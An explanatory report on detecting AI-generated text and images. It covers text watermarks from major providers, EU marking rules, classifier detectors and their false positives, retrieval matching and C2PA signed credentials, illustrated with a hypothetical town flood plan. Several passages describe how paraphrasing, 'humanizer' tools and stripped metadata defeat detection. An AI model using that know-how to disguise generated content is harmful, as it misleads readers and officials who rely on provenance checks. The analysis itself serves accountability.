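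The 98.4% from 2023 is not directly comparable, because the green-list test used a stronger watermark and a less advanced model. The difference in models may matter a lot. According to Dathathri and colleagues, larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next word, which leaves fewer choices for the key to influence. A better model might therefore write a more accurate flood plan with a weaker watermark.

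### Which providers mark their text

Google started watermarking text earliest. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) presented the method, and Google has marked text in its Gemini apps since that year. It later made the software freely available, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported.

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, when the EU's marking duty took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. At first only new models had the watermark, but the company has since added it to older ones. The list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now covers 19 models. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models,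 it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. A chapter that Saltmere's consultant drafted with Claude in the spring of 2026 would have no watermark, because the models didn't add one then.

According to Anthropic, the watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. It can show that Claude was probably involved in writing a resident's letter, but not which resident used Claude.

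OpenAI had developed a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues list two of its reasons: even a low error rate would wrongly flag many texts at its scale, and the burden would fall more heavily on people who use AI because they are writing in a second language. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the EU duty took effect, says the company was still working on marks for text.

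OpenAI announced a text watermarking system called textGrain in October 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that it covers eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU. Companies anywhere that build their own software on OpenAI's models can choose to switch it on, so text from another company's planning tool carries the mark only if that company opts in. A city manager in Georgia who drafts an ordinance in ChatGPT today would still get unmarked text.

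OpenAI's own figures are better than those from the open-weight tests. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI detects its watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The share drops to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

Whether an open-weight model marks its text depends on whoever runs it. SynthID-Text works in the software that picks the tokens, and the user controls that software on a downloaded model. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* encourages developers to build watermarking into the model itself and to make the watermark easy for other companies to use. Developers who only release a model can join the Code voluntarily, while a company that turns the model into a service for the EU market is legally required to mark the output.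 Meta, which publishes the open-weight Llama models, has signed the Code, but a copy of Llama on a consultant's laptop may or may not mark its text. It is unclear how many open-weight developers supply their models with marking switched on.

### Who can use a detector

Under the Code's general rule, the public can check content for marks free of charge. For text watermarks, however, providers may limit checking to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results can be unreliable and might mislead people. This limit is supposed to end when better detectors become standard.

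Anthropic and OpenAI both use this exception. Anthropic's detector is in what it calls a private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a gradual introduction that starts with researchers.

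In Saltmere, the local newspaper or an environmental group could apply to Anthropic for access to the watermark test. The consultant's firm might get access as a business customer. The council's planning department may or may not count as a regulator, and a resident who suspects that AI wrote page 12 has no access. Watermarks therefore let certain institutions identify AI text in the plan, but its readers depend on someone else to run the test and publish the result.

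The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives some protection to anyone who does get access. The provider must not keep a copy of the submitted text, which matters for a confidential draft. On request, it must also supply the result as a digitally signed file with the time of the check and a digital fingerprint of the text. An inspector could then confirm that the result belongs to the version of the plan the council published.

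### What a positive or negative result supports

A watermark detector checks only whether a text contains one provider's mark. Delbianco and colleagues stress that this differs from checking whether AI or a person wrote it. Text without the mark may be human writing, the output of another company's model, output that the provider never marked, or marked text that someone has since rewritten. For example, a detector for Claude's mark will find nothing in a plan that ChatGPT wrote in full.

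A positive result is evidence that the provider's model chose many of the words. It doesn't show who had the ideas, where the figures came from or whether anybody checked them. Anthropic says that its watermark can't be used to distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Translation is the clearest case, because Claude chooses every word, so a plan written entirely by people is watermarked throughout once Claude translates it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press offices that the same could happen to press releases they only wanted to clean up, translate or format.

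Proofreading usually has less effect. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the author's, and the corrections may be too few for a detector to find the watermark. The table applies this to six ways of producing the Saltmere plan.

| How the plan was made | Likely result for Claude's mark | Conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude drafted it and the consultant changed little | Positive, if the text is long and varied enough | Nobody checked it |
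| A planner wrote it and Claude corrected the grammar | Negative | Nobody used AI |
| A planner wrote it and Claude translated it | Positive | Claude devised the proposals |
| A planner wrote it and Claude reworded most of it | Positive | Claude supplied the figures |
| Claude drafted it and a person translated it | Negative | A person wrote the original |
| Claude drafted it and the consultant rewrote most of it | Negative or unclear | Claude had no influence on it |

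Two of the plans that tested positive had entirely human content, and two that tested negative had content largely from Claude. The watermark depends on the wording, while a council usually wants to know where the content came from. A positive result also doesn't prove that the council should have labelled the plan, since text doesn't need a label if it has been properly reviewed and someone has editorial responsibility for it.

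Ordinary editing weakens the evidence out of proportion to the number of words changed. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so changing a single word can spoil five scores. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only 59% of the scores survive (0.9 to the fifth power). Because the detector can't distinguish these from the spoiled scores, it has to average them all and needs almost three times as much text to reach the same level of confidence.

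They argue that a detector should be able to report that a watermark is supported, that it is not supported, or that the result is inconclusive. In their simulation of a simple tournament watermark, they changed 10% of the tokens in marked texts. At 200 tokens, the detector correctly reported a watermark in 24% of the texts, and two-thirds of the results were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it reported a watermark in 90%. These numbers come from artificial text and a single tournament round, so they don't predict how a commercial detector would perform, but they illustrate that whether a test is worth running can depend on the document's length.

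A detector's confident "no" can be wrong if the text has been edited. In the same simulation, Delbianco and colleagues set the detector's thresholds using unedited text, then tested it on watermarked texts in which they had replaced 15% of the tokens. It wrongly reported "not supported" for 80% to nearly 100% of them. When they set the thresholds using text with the same amount of editing, the error rate stayed near the intended 10%, but many more results were inconclusive. A planning document normally goes through several rounds of comments before publication, so a detector tuned on unedited model output could wrongly report "not supported" for almost any AI-drafted plan.

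False positives matter more when someone tests many documents. Suppose the 230 comments on Saltmere's plan are each about 200 tokens long, and that ChatGPT wrote 30 of them with the watermark on and residents wrote the other 200 themselves. With OpenAI's figures, the detector would flag 24 of the ChatGPT comments and 2 of the others. If the residents who used ChatGPT had each changed a quarter of the words, it would flag only 5 of their comments, but still 2 of the others. A council that treated all seven as suspicious would be wrong about two and would miss 25 ChatGPT comments.

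### Standards, and the tests behind them

Detection rates for text watermarks are hard to compare. OpenAI reports 80% detection at 200 tokens, while Nemecek and colleagues measured 39% for SynthID-Text, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The difference could come from the watermark, the model, the detector or the choice of test passages, and nobody outside OpenAI can find out which.

Nemecek and colleagues consider this the real failure of watermarking policy. Published research shows that a mark usually remains detectable after light editing but not after thorough rewriting. This contradicts both complaints that users made after Anthropic's announcement in August: some said the mark was too easy to remove to be useful, and others said nobody could ever escape it. But that research concerns the published method. Anthropic hasn't released matching outputs with and without the watermark, or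 disclosed how strong the mark is or what share of its text is too predictable to be marked. A provider could leave most of a regulation-heavy chapter unmarked without any outsider noticing.

Privacy promises are even harder to check. SynthID-Text as published stores nothing about the user, but a provider that gave each customer a separate key could still identify which customer generated a text by trying the keys until one fits. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to anybody, and there is no evidence that it uses keys this way, but only an audit of its key management could confirm that it doesn't. This matters to residents who use AI to write letters objecting to a plan, because a traceable watermark could identify them.

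*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) shows how little outsiders can establish about Claude's watermark without the company's help. Desyatirikov had no access to the key or the detector, so he looked for traces of the watermark in thousands of Claude's answers to specially designed prompts. A published test found nothing in ten set-ups, even though Anthropic had stated that the model was watermarked. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the planned analysis was inconclusive because the model had refused some prompts more often than others. Further checks in November made a watermark the most plausible explanation. One older model showed the pattern only after Anthropic had added it to the list of watermarked models. Another model on the list still showed nothing, and Desyatirikov concludes that only the provider's detector can settle whether the answers are watermarked.

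Nemecek and colleagues call for five changes. Providers should release matched outputs and a detector that gives a score, not just a verdict, and should disclose how they configured the watermark. The other three changes, which need cooperation, are accredited auditors with access to the keys and error rates, a shared test procedure, and a common way to query every provider's detector. The test procedure should report results by language, because earlier evaluations in 11 languages found that detection works better in some than in others. No provider has published results by language for its own system, so a council that writes its plans in Slovenian or Maltese can't tell how far the English results apply.

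The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* addresses part of this criticism by requiring signatories to measure their detectors' error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects, including texts that their own system didn't produce. Signatories must also test whether marks survive common changes such as word substitution, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning, and whether they resist deliberate tampering. Printing and scanning matter for planning because many documents still reach the public as scanned paper.

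The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027 in at least one of several ways. They can offer a standard method for querying one another's detectors, put a publicly readable sign in the content that shows which detector to use, join a shared detection service, or choose another solution that achieves a comparable result. Nemecek and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they write that the Code specifies nothing about cooperation between providers.

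The criticism about independent testing is valid. The Code specifies "low error rates" but gives no threshold. Until recognised benchmarks exist, a provider may rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities can review but don't have to repeat. Two companies can therefore both comply even if their detectors differ greatly in quality, and a council that receives a result from either has no common scale for judging it.

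The Code requires signatories to watermark free-form text, meaning text outside a file that could hold metadata, if it is longer than 200 tokens. The law firm Freshfields reads this to mean that shorter text needs no watermark. Many residents' comments would be below the limit, as would most captions, table entries and short questionnaire answers.

The Code accepts that watermarks are less reliable in texts of about 200 tokens, so detection cannot be assumed to work from that length. Delbianco and colleagues warn that a duty to mark text does not guarantee that someone can find the mark. They propose that providers publish a certificate before releasing a system, listing the text lengths, languages and amounts of editing for which the detector has passed its tests. The certificate would also have to state how predictable the tested texts were. In their simulation, the detector was undecided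 about 5% of the texts in one set and 52% in another with the same length and amount of editing, because the second set gave the model fewer real choices of words. A certificate based on news articles would therefore give little indication of how well the detector works on a chapter of flood regulations.

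## Detecting AI text without a watermark

Someone who finds no watermark in a text, or cannot test for one, can try two other ways to find out whether AI wrote it. A classifier makes an estimate based on the text's style. Matching compares the text with stored copies of what a provider's models have written, which works only if the provider keeps such copies and lets somebody search them.

### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

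To build a detector, developers collect text known to be human-written, usually because it predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and generate other text with language models. Training software then finds features that differ between the two collections, such as certain words and phrases, and gives each a weight. Some detectors also measure how predictable the words are. GPTZero, for instance, relies on this predictability and how much it varies through the text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

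The classifier gives a new text a score and flags the text as AI-generated if the score reaches a threshold. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines the false-positive rate as the share of human texts that the classifier flags as AI, and the false-negative rate as the share of AI texts that it misses. A higher threshold flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts.

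Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then adjust the detection threshold to stay below it. The texts used for this adjustment should resemble the ones the institution will check, so Saltmere could use residents' letters from before November 2022. A small town may not have enough letters to measure a low rate reliably, since a cap of 0.5% allows only one false flag in 200 human texts.

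### AI text in two parliaments

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish parliament. For each country, they took 1,400 texts from 2014 to about 2020 as human examples. To make the AI examples, a Gemini model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a full text from the summary alone, because a politician who uses AI would typically start with a few key points. Gemini wrote all the Swedish AI texts and half the English ones, and GPT-5 mini wrote the other half.

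The classifier looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each starts with the weight

w = (a − h) / (a + h)

where a is the number of times it occurs in the AI texts and h the number of times in the human ones. A phrase with 30 occurrences in AI texts and 10 in human texts starts at 0.5, and one that only people used starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights over many rounds to reduce errors. To judge a text, the software adds up the weights of its words and word pairs, plus a constant, and reports AI if the total is zero or more.

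Anyone can therefore see which words led to a verdict. One AI-written paragraph on foreign policy had a total of 13.6. Changing only "United Kingdom" to "UK", which human authors wrote more often, lowered the total to 8.8. Replacing several other words lowered it to 2.9, which still counts as AI. When the researchers asked Gemini for a more human version, the total fell slightly below zero, but the paragraph became much shorter.

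The classifier correctly labelled 95.0% of English paragraphs and 97.2% of Swedish paragraphs outside its training data. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. The researchers then applied it to 4,209 UK statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026, first to each document as a whole and then to each paragraph. In the second test, they counted a document if the classifier flagged at least one of its paragraphs. They excluded paragraphs shorter than 30 words and those for which the classifier's result was uncertain.

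| UK year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

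Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no document that disclosed the use of AI. Non-binding guidelines from the Inter-Parliamentary Union recommend labels on AI-assisted documents.

The classifier labels each text as either human or AI, so it can't show how much of a document a model wrote, or distinguish drafting from heavy editing. All the AI training texts came from current models, although a politician in 2023 would have used an older one. The researchers also warn against comparing the countries, because AI text may be easier to detect in one language than in the other. The UK's 2026 jump in whole documents classified as AI is based on very few texts. At the average publication rate, about 260 statements would have appeared by the end of April, and 2.1% of 260 is five or six.

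### Why a total can be sound when a verdict is not

ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the 2.4% of UK statements with a flagged paragraph in that year were almost certainly false positives. If the classifier made errors at the same rate in 2026, AI contributed to about 13% of statements, not 15.5%. The error rate may have changed, since it was already 3.5% in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Using 3.5% instead gives an estimate of about 12%. The two answers are close because a researcher can subtract the expected errors from a total without knowing which documents they are in. (Both assume that the classifier catches every AI text. If it misses some, the true share is higher.)

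This correction doesn't help in judging a single minister's statement. By the same calculation, between one in eight and one in five of the statements flagged in 2026 had no AI paragraph, as did at least half of those flagged in 2023. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the minister, a speechwriter or an aide used the model.

Researchers can estimate the share of AI-assisted documents in a collection without judging each one. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) compares how often certain words appear in articles before and after language models became available. It estimates that the share of articles written with AI assistance had reached 89% by the end of 2025, though any one article can be hard to tell from human writing.

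Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, applied the commercial detector Pangram to 3,068 US and Chinese government documents. In 2021 it flagged almost no text in any of their ten sources. By early 2026 it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones, with wide margins of error. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which helped write the country's labelling rules, had one of the higher Chinese averages, at 13%. AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, showed no sign of AI writing. Atkinson and O'Bryan, who had a grant from Pangram, propose using such trends to decide where to look more closely, but warn against confident claims about single documents.

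All these estimates depend on human writing staying roughly the same. If civil servants pick up phrases from the AI text they read, a classifier will count some of their own sentences as AI-written.

### A thousand consultation responses

Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 responses to a consultation on flood policy. Its detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. How far the ministry can trust a flag depends on how many responses AI wrote.

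| | 100 responses are AI-written | 10 responses are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI responses flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Human responses flagged | 18 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |

In the second case, most of the flagged responses are human because the detector can wrongly flag any of the 990 human responses. The ministry can still estimate the total number of AI responses. From the number of flags, it subtracts the 20 false flags it would expect if every response were human, then divides by 0.88, the difference between the rates at which the detector flags AI and human responses. This gives 100 AI responses for 108 flags and about 10 for 29 flags.

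This is also why a detector's score is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a student's essay that a detector scores as "98% AI-generated". That number can't be the probability that AI wrote the essay unless it accounts for how common AI essays are in that class.

Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). If the ministry did this and 10 of the responses it received were AI-generated, it would discard about 20 responses that people wrote themselves in order to remove 9 AI-generated ones, some of which may express the real views of residents who needed help with writing. Even if 100 were AI-generated, it would discard 18 people's own responses. It would be fairer to check that every sender exists, whatever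 the detector reports.

Real consultations may well resemble the second case. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes running Pangram on 144 comments to the US communications regulator, mostly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. Pangram classified two as fully AI-generated. A detector with a false-positive rate of 2% would flag about three comments even if people had written them all. Pangram's rate seems to be much lower, so the two flags may be right, but the count alone doesn't show that they are.

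A journalist investigating an official would probably test more than one document, which raises the risk of a false accusation. If a planning officer wrote 50 memos without AI, the chance that this detector flags at least one is 64%, assuming that the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since the same person wrote all the memos. An officer whose style happens to resemble a model's could get ten flags for that one reason, so the flags would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

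A second detector may repeat the first one's mistake. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the ghostwriter Sally McGraw lost a possible job after several tools flagged a sample that she says she wrote entirely herself. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors have no such evidence. A flag is a reasonable ground for asking an official how she wrote a memo, but it is much too weak to justify reprimanding her or publishing a news story accusing her of using AI.

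### How accurate current detectors are

The best commercial detectors have a false-positive rate below 2%, at least on ordinary English prose. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that established authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or six false flags in 1,000 human responses.

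The detectors also caught nearly everything that recent models wrote from a simple prompt. But when models imitated an author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the texts, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. A consultant who gives a model last year's plan as an example is doing much the same, without intending to deceive.

In Jabarian and Imas' tests, only Pangram could wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of human text without getting worse at detecting AI text. Free detectors can be far worse. The open-source detector they tested wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the work, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

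*Who Wrote This?* recounts the best-known warning that detectors misjudge non-native writers, a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the essays were revised with AI assistance, the rate fell to 11.6%.

Newer results depend heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, and found false-positive rates from 0.0% to 100%. Corrections by native speakers at an editing company, which employs one of the researchers, lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. So a detector need not be unfair to non-native writers, but a resident whose letter is flagged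 would have to know which detector the council used.

Detectors can wrongly flag formal prose as AI-generated because careful writers often choose the predictable words that detectors associate with AI. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 56% of formal essays written by people, at a setting meant to limit false positives to 1%.

False positives have been rarer for government documents so far. Pangram flagged almost nothing in those from 2021, and the parliamentary classifier wrongly flagged only one whole document per country from before ChatGPT. Neither test included a zoning plan or an environmental assessment, which follow much stricter templates. Kirichenko (2026) shows in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* that writing conditions can affect detection scores. When the same model did the same task in Russian under differently worded instructions, the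 scores from all four detection methods changed, three in one direction and one in the other.

Detectors are even less useful to councils that work in smaller languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of the human passages as AI. After the researchers reset the thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%, none detected more than 1.3% of the AI passages.

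Detectors also can't enforce a rule that allows AI for polishing but not for drafting. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini improve the prose of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals, but they flagged 64% and 38% of the improved versions, respectively. After AI-written versions were run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, at most 4% remained flagged. A council that relied on these tools would be more likely to question a resident who used AI to tidy up her letter than a lobby group that used a humanizer to hide that AI had written its submission.

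### Matching a text against stored outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposes that providers keep a searchable record of everything their models write. The provider converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its content. To check a text, the provider converts it the same way and finds the most similar entry in the record. An unaltered copy has a similarity score of 1.0 and a paraphrase scores lower, so lowering the threshold for a match catches more rewritten text but also flags more human text that happens to be similar.

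A match with stored text can be much better evidence than a classifier's score, because an inspector could compare that text with page 12 of the plan. In a similar case in Kingsland, the evidence came from the manager's own chat history.

But a match doesn't prove that the AI wrote the text. If a resident asks ChatGPT to correct her letter, the provider's record will contain a nearly identical text, although she wrote it. The date of the record also matters, because anyone can paste a plan into a chatbot after it is published and have it repeated back. Repeated rewriting can also defeat this method. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, cites a finding that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce detection accuracy by 75%. The survey suggests that the records could still be useful in court, where parties may ask for access to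 them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes a tool for the public that would let readers highlight a passage and see exact matches from elsewhere on the internet. The memo calls this "fuzzy" provenance because a match doesn't always reveal the origin. For example, a quotation from the flood regulations would match hundreds of pages that have nothing to do with AI.

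One option in the memo is for AI companies to let search engines index what their free models write, leaving out users' prompts and personal information. According to the memo, people might still work out who the user was. In a town of 9,000, an objection that mentions the nursing home behind the embankment and the writer's back garden could be enough to identify the writer. Asking users for consent would protect them better, but as more people declined, a search that found no match would become weaker evidence that these models hadn't written the text.

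### Making detection a condition of release

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, want the law to require a company to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting a model's output before it releases the model to the public. The company would have to offer the tool free to everyone but could choose the method, such as a watermark or a searchable record. They argue that differences in style between human and AI text will shrink as models improve, and that only the developer can build in a more dependable means of detection.

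Their prediction has come only partly true. Three years later, commercial classifiers still catch nearly all plainly prompted text, but they miss much of the text that imitates a particular author. The case for putting the duty on developers doesn't depend on the prediction, though, because outsiders can't add a watermark or search a company's records. The proposal would let a Saltmere resident check page 12 herself, which goes further than the EU's current rules, under which providers may reserve their text detectors for experts.

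Open-weight models are the hardest case. Knott and colleagues concede that enforcement would be more difficult for these models, but note that most derive from a few well-known ones, whose licences could require users to keep the detection mechanism. This would work for a consultancy that respects licences, but would have little effect on users who ignore them.

The proposal also leaves open what "reliable" means. Knott and colleagues would have regulators set acceptable error rates when they interpret the law, and would judge a detector against current evasion methods. A model could therefore pass the test at its release and fail a year later, when nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A free public detector would even help users evade detection, because they could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

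A resident who doesn't know which model wrote a plan would have to try every company's detector. Knott and colleagues suggest a single tool that queries all the common detectors and combines their results. But the false positives would add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, almost 10% of human texts will be flagged by at least one detector.

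## Signed metadata in documents, maps and images

A resident can find out where a picture came from without a detector if the file contains a note about its origin. Any program can write such a note into a file's metadata, but any other program can change it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has therefore developed an open standard for signed notes, called Content Credentials.

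### Making and checking a Content Credential

The standard relies on hashes and digital signatures. The hash of a file is a short number that changes completely if even one byte changes. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate from some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check.

Suppose Saltmere's consultant uses an AI image generator to make the rendering of the riverside path. Under the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the generator's software does four things:

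1. It writes statements about the picture, such as the date, the name of the software and the fact that a generative model created it.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the credential, because the credential can't contain a hash of itself.
3. It lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It stores all of this in the file, together with a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key.

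To check the picture, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the claim. If even one pixel has changed, the two differ. The software then checks the signature using the public key in the certificate. A forger could calculate a new hash for an altered picture, but can't sign it in the provider's name without the secret key. Finally, the software checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on a list that C2PA maintains.

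Checking the signer against a known trust list is necessary because anyone can make a certificate. Someone could make one in the name of "Saltmere Town Council" and use it to sign a fake flood map. The hash would match and the signature would be mathematically correct. C2PA (2025) therefore distinguishes a valid credential from a trusted one, whose signer is associated with a known trust list.

A flood plan may stay in force for decades, much longer than a typical signing certificate remains valid. C2PA's implementation guidance strongly recommends adding a time-stamp from an independent service when signing. Someone checking the plan in 2046 could then see that the council signed it while the certificate was still valid.

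### What the signer vouches for

A valid, trusted credential shows who vouched for a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the plan is correct. If the council signs a PDF that gives the number of flooded homes as 1,140 when the correct number is 412, the signature will still be valid. C2PA intends its specifications to establish only that provenance data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and is free from tampering, not to judge whether the data is good or bad.

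Even the statements about origin may be false. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, points out that the standard doesn't require anyone to verify them before signing. A true statement can also mislead. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will sign a photograph of an AI rendering on a computer screen, correctly stating that the camera took it.

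The authorities on C2PA's list issue certificates for hardware and software, so the credential on the rendering would normally show which company's product made the picture, not that Saltmere's council approved it. The company, as signer, doesn't necessarily vouch for everything in the credential. If the consultant types "shows the approved embankment height" into a description field, the software can list this as information it gathered, separately from the statements the company takes responsibility for.

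A council can vouch for a file by adding an identity assertion, a second signature with its own certificate. According to C2PA, people should generally take this to mean that the named organisation authorised the file or helped make it. This is probably the more useful signature for residents, because it lets them check whether a flood map on a campaign group's website is really the council's.

The council would have to guard its signing key. If its publishing system automatically signs every PDF that staff upload, anyone who can log in can issue a document in the council's name with a valid credential.

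Fritz also objects that certificates can be expensive, that companies partly decide which ones software accepts, and that when a credential is stored on a server, its operator can see who is checking which file. He criticises the standard for accepting signatures whose certificates have expired or been revoked. But if software rejected every expired certificate, the credentials in a council's archive would all fail within a few years, even those with a time-stamp from before the expiry. Revocation is a harder problem, because an authority may discover the theft of a key only months after the thief began using it.

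Fritz describes a simpler alternative called SEAL, which signs a file's existing metadata and publishes the public key through the domain name system. Saltmere could publish its key under its own web address, so anyone could check a signature without relying on a central list. A valid signature would prove only that whoever controls the address signed the file, so residents would still have to notice if the address was a misspelt imitation of the council's.

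### One rendering, from generator to website

Suppose all the consultant's programs support Content Credentials. The image generator has to record that a trained model created the picture. It can also record which model and what she gave it, such as the prompt or a photograph of the riverbank today. If it records the prompt, an inspector can see whether it included the extra 60 centimetres of embankment.

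The consultant then opens the picture in an image editor, crops it and uses AI to replace a parked van with a bench. When she exports the result, the editor adds a second credential and keeps the first in the file. The second credential names the original picture as the parent, lists the crop and identifies the bench as an edit made with a generative model.

The edit history records little detail. If someone paints over the top of an embankment in a picture to make the river visible, the entry may contain only "edited", perhaps with the description "Paintbrush tool". A checker couldn't tell that the picture now shows the embankment too low. A thumbnail of the original could help, but the standard doesn't require one, and it might be too small to show the difference.

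When she puts the picture into the plan, the PDF software can attach the picture's credential to the image inside the document. It can also add a credential for the whole PDF that lists the picture as a component. A resident who downloads the plan from the council's website could then trace the picture back to the image generator. The table shows how each step can go wrong.

| Step | A checker sees, if nothing is lost | Example of a loss | A checker sees after the loss |
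|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A generative model made the picture, and nobody has changed it since | The consultant takes a screenshot and uses that | Nothing about the origin |
| Editing | The original picture and a list of edits | An older editor changes the pixels but keeps the old credential | A warning that the picture and the credential don't match |
| Insertion in the PDF | A signed document with an AI picture in it | The layout program compresses the picture and drops its metadata | A signed document with no mention of AI |
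| Publication | The same as in the PDF | The website makes a smaller copy of the picture as a preview | Nothing on the preview, but a full history in the PDF |

The loss in the PDF may be the most misleading, because the document still has a valid signature. A resident who finds no mention of AI in a signed plan could easily conclude that the architect drew the riverside path by hand.

It is hard to say how often metadata survives in practice. C2PA writes that older platforms may routinely remove or corrupt it, for instance when a social network changes a picture's resolution. Fritz writes that many image hosts remove large blocks of metadata to save space, and that a credential often exceeds 10 kilobytes, which can be larger than the picture itself. His comparison of marking methods gives no survival rate for any platform or type of conversion. A council can test its own website by uploading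 a signed picture, downloading it and checking both copies.

Files are easier to check than text. Anthropic offers everyone a free tool that looks for Claude's credentials in files, but limits its text watermark detector to selected organisations. Claude attaches these credentials to the supported file types it creates, such as PNG and JPEG images. A credential shows only that Claude processed the file. If an engineer draws a flood map and a consultant asks Claude to convert it to PNG, the map can carry Claude's credential even though the engineer drew all of it.

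### Finding a lost credential again

A file can regain a lost credential if someone prepared for the loss before publication. The consultant's software embeds an identification number in the picture's pixels as an invisible watermark and stores a copy of the credential in a searchable database, which C2PA calls a manifest repository.

If a resident later finds the rendering on social media without its metadata, software can read the watermark's number from the pixels and use it to fetch the credential from the database. It can then compare the picture's fingerprint with the one stored in the credential, to guard against a forger who copies the watermark from one picture to another. A fingerprint describes what a picture looks like and, unlike a hash, is meant to stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the picture.

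If the picture has no watermark, the software can search by fingerprint alone. The results are less certain, because different pictures can have the same fingerprint. Two renderings of Saltmere's riverside that differ only in the height of the embankment might well match, even though residents care about that difference. C2PA recommends that a person look at the picture to confirm the match.

Searching the database can also reveal a swapped credential. Someone could remove the credential from Saltmere's rendering, sign the picture with their own key and present it as a photograph of a finished wall in another town. The search would return the original credential with an earlier timestamp, which is a good reason to distrust the later one.

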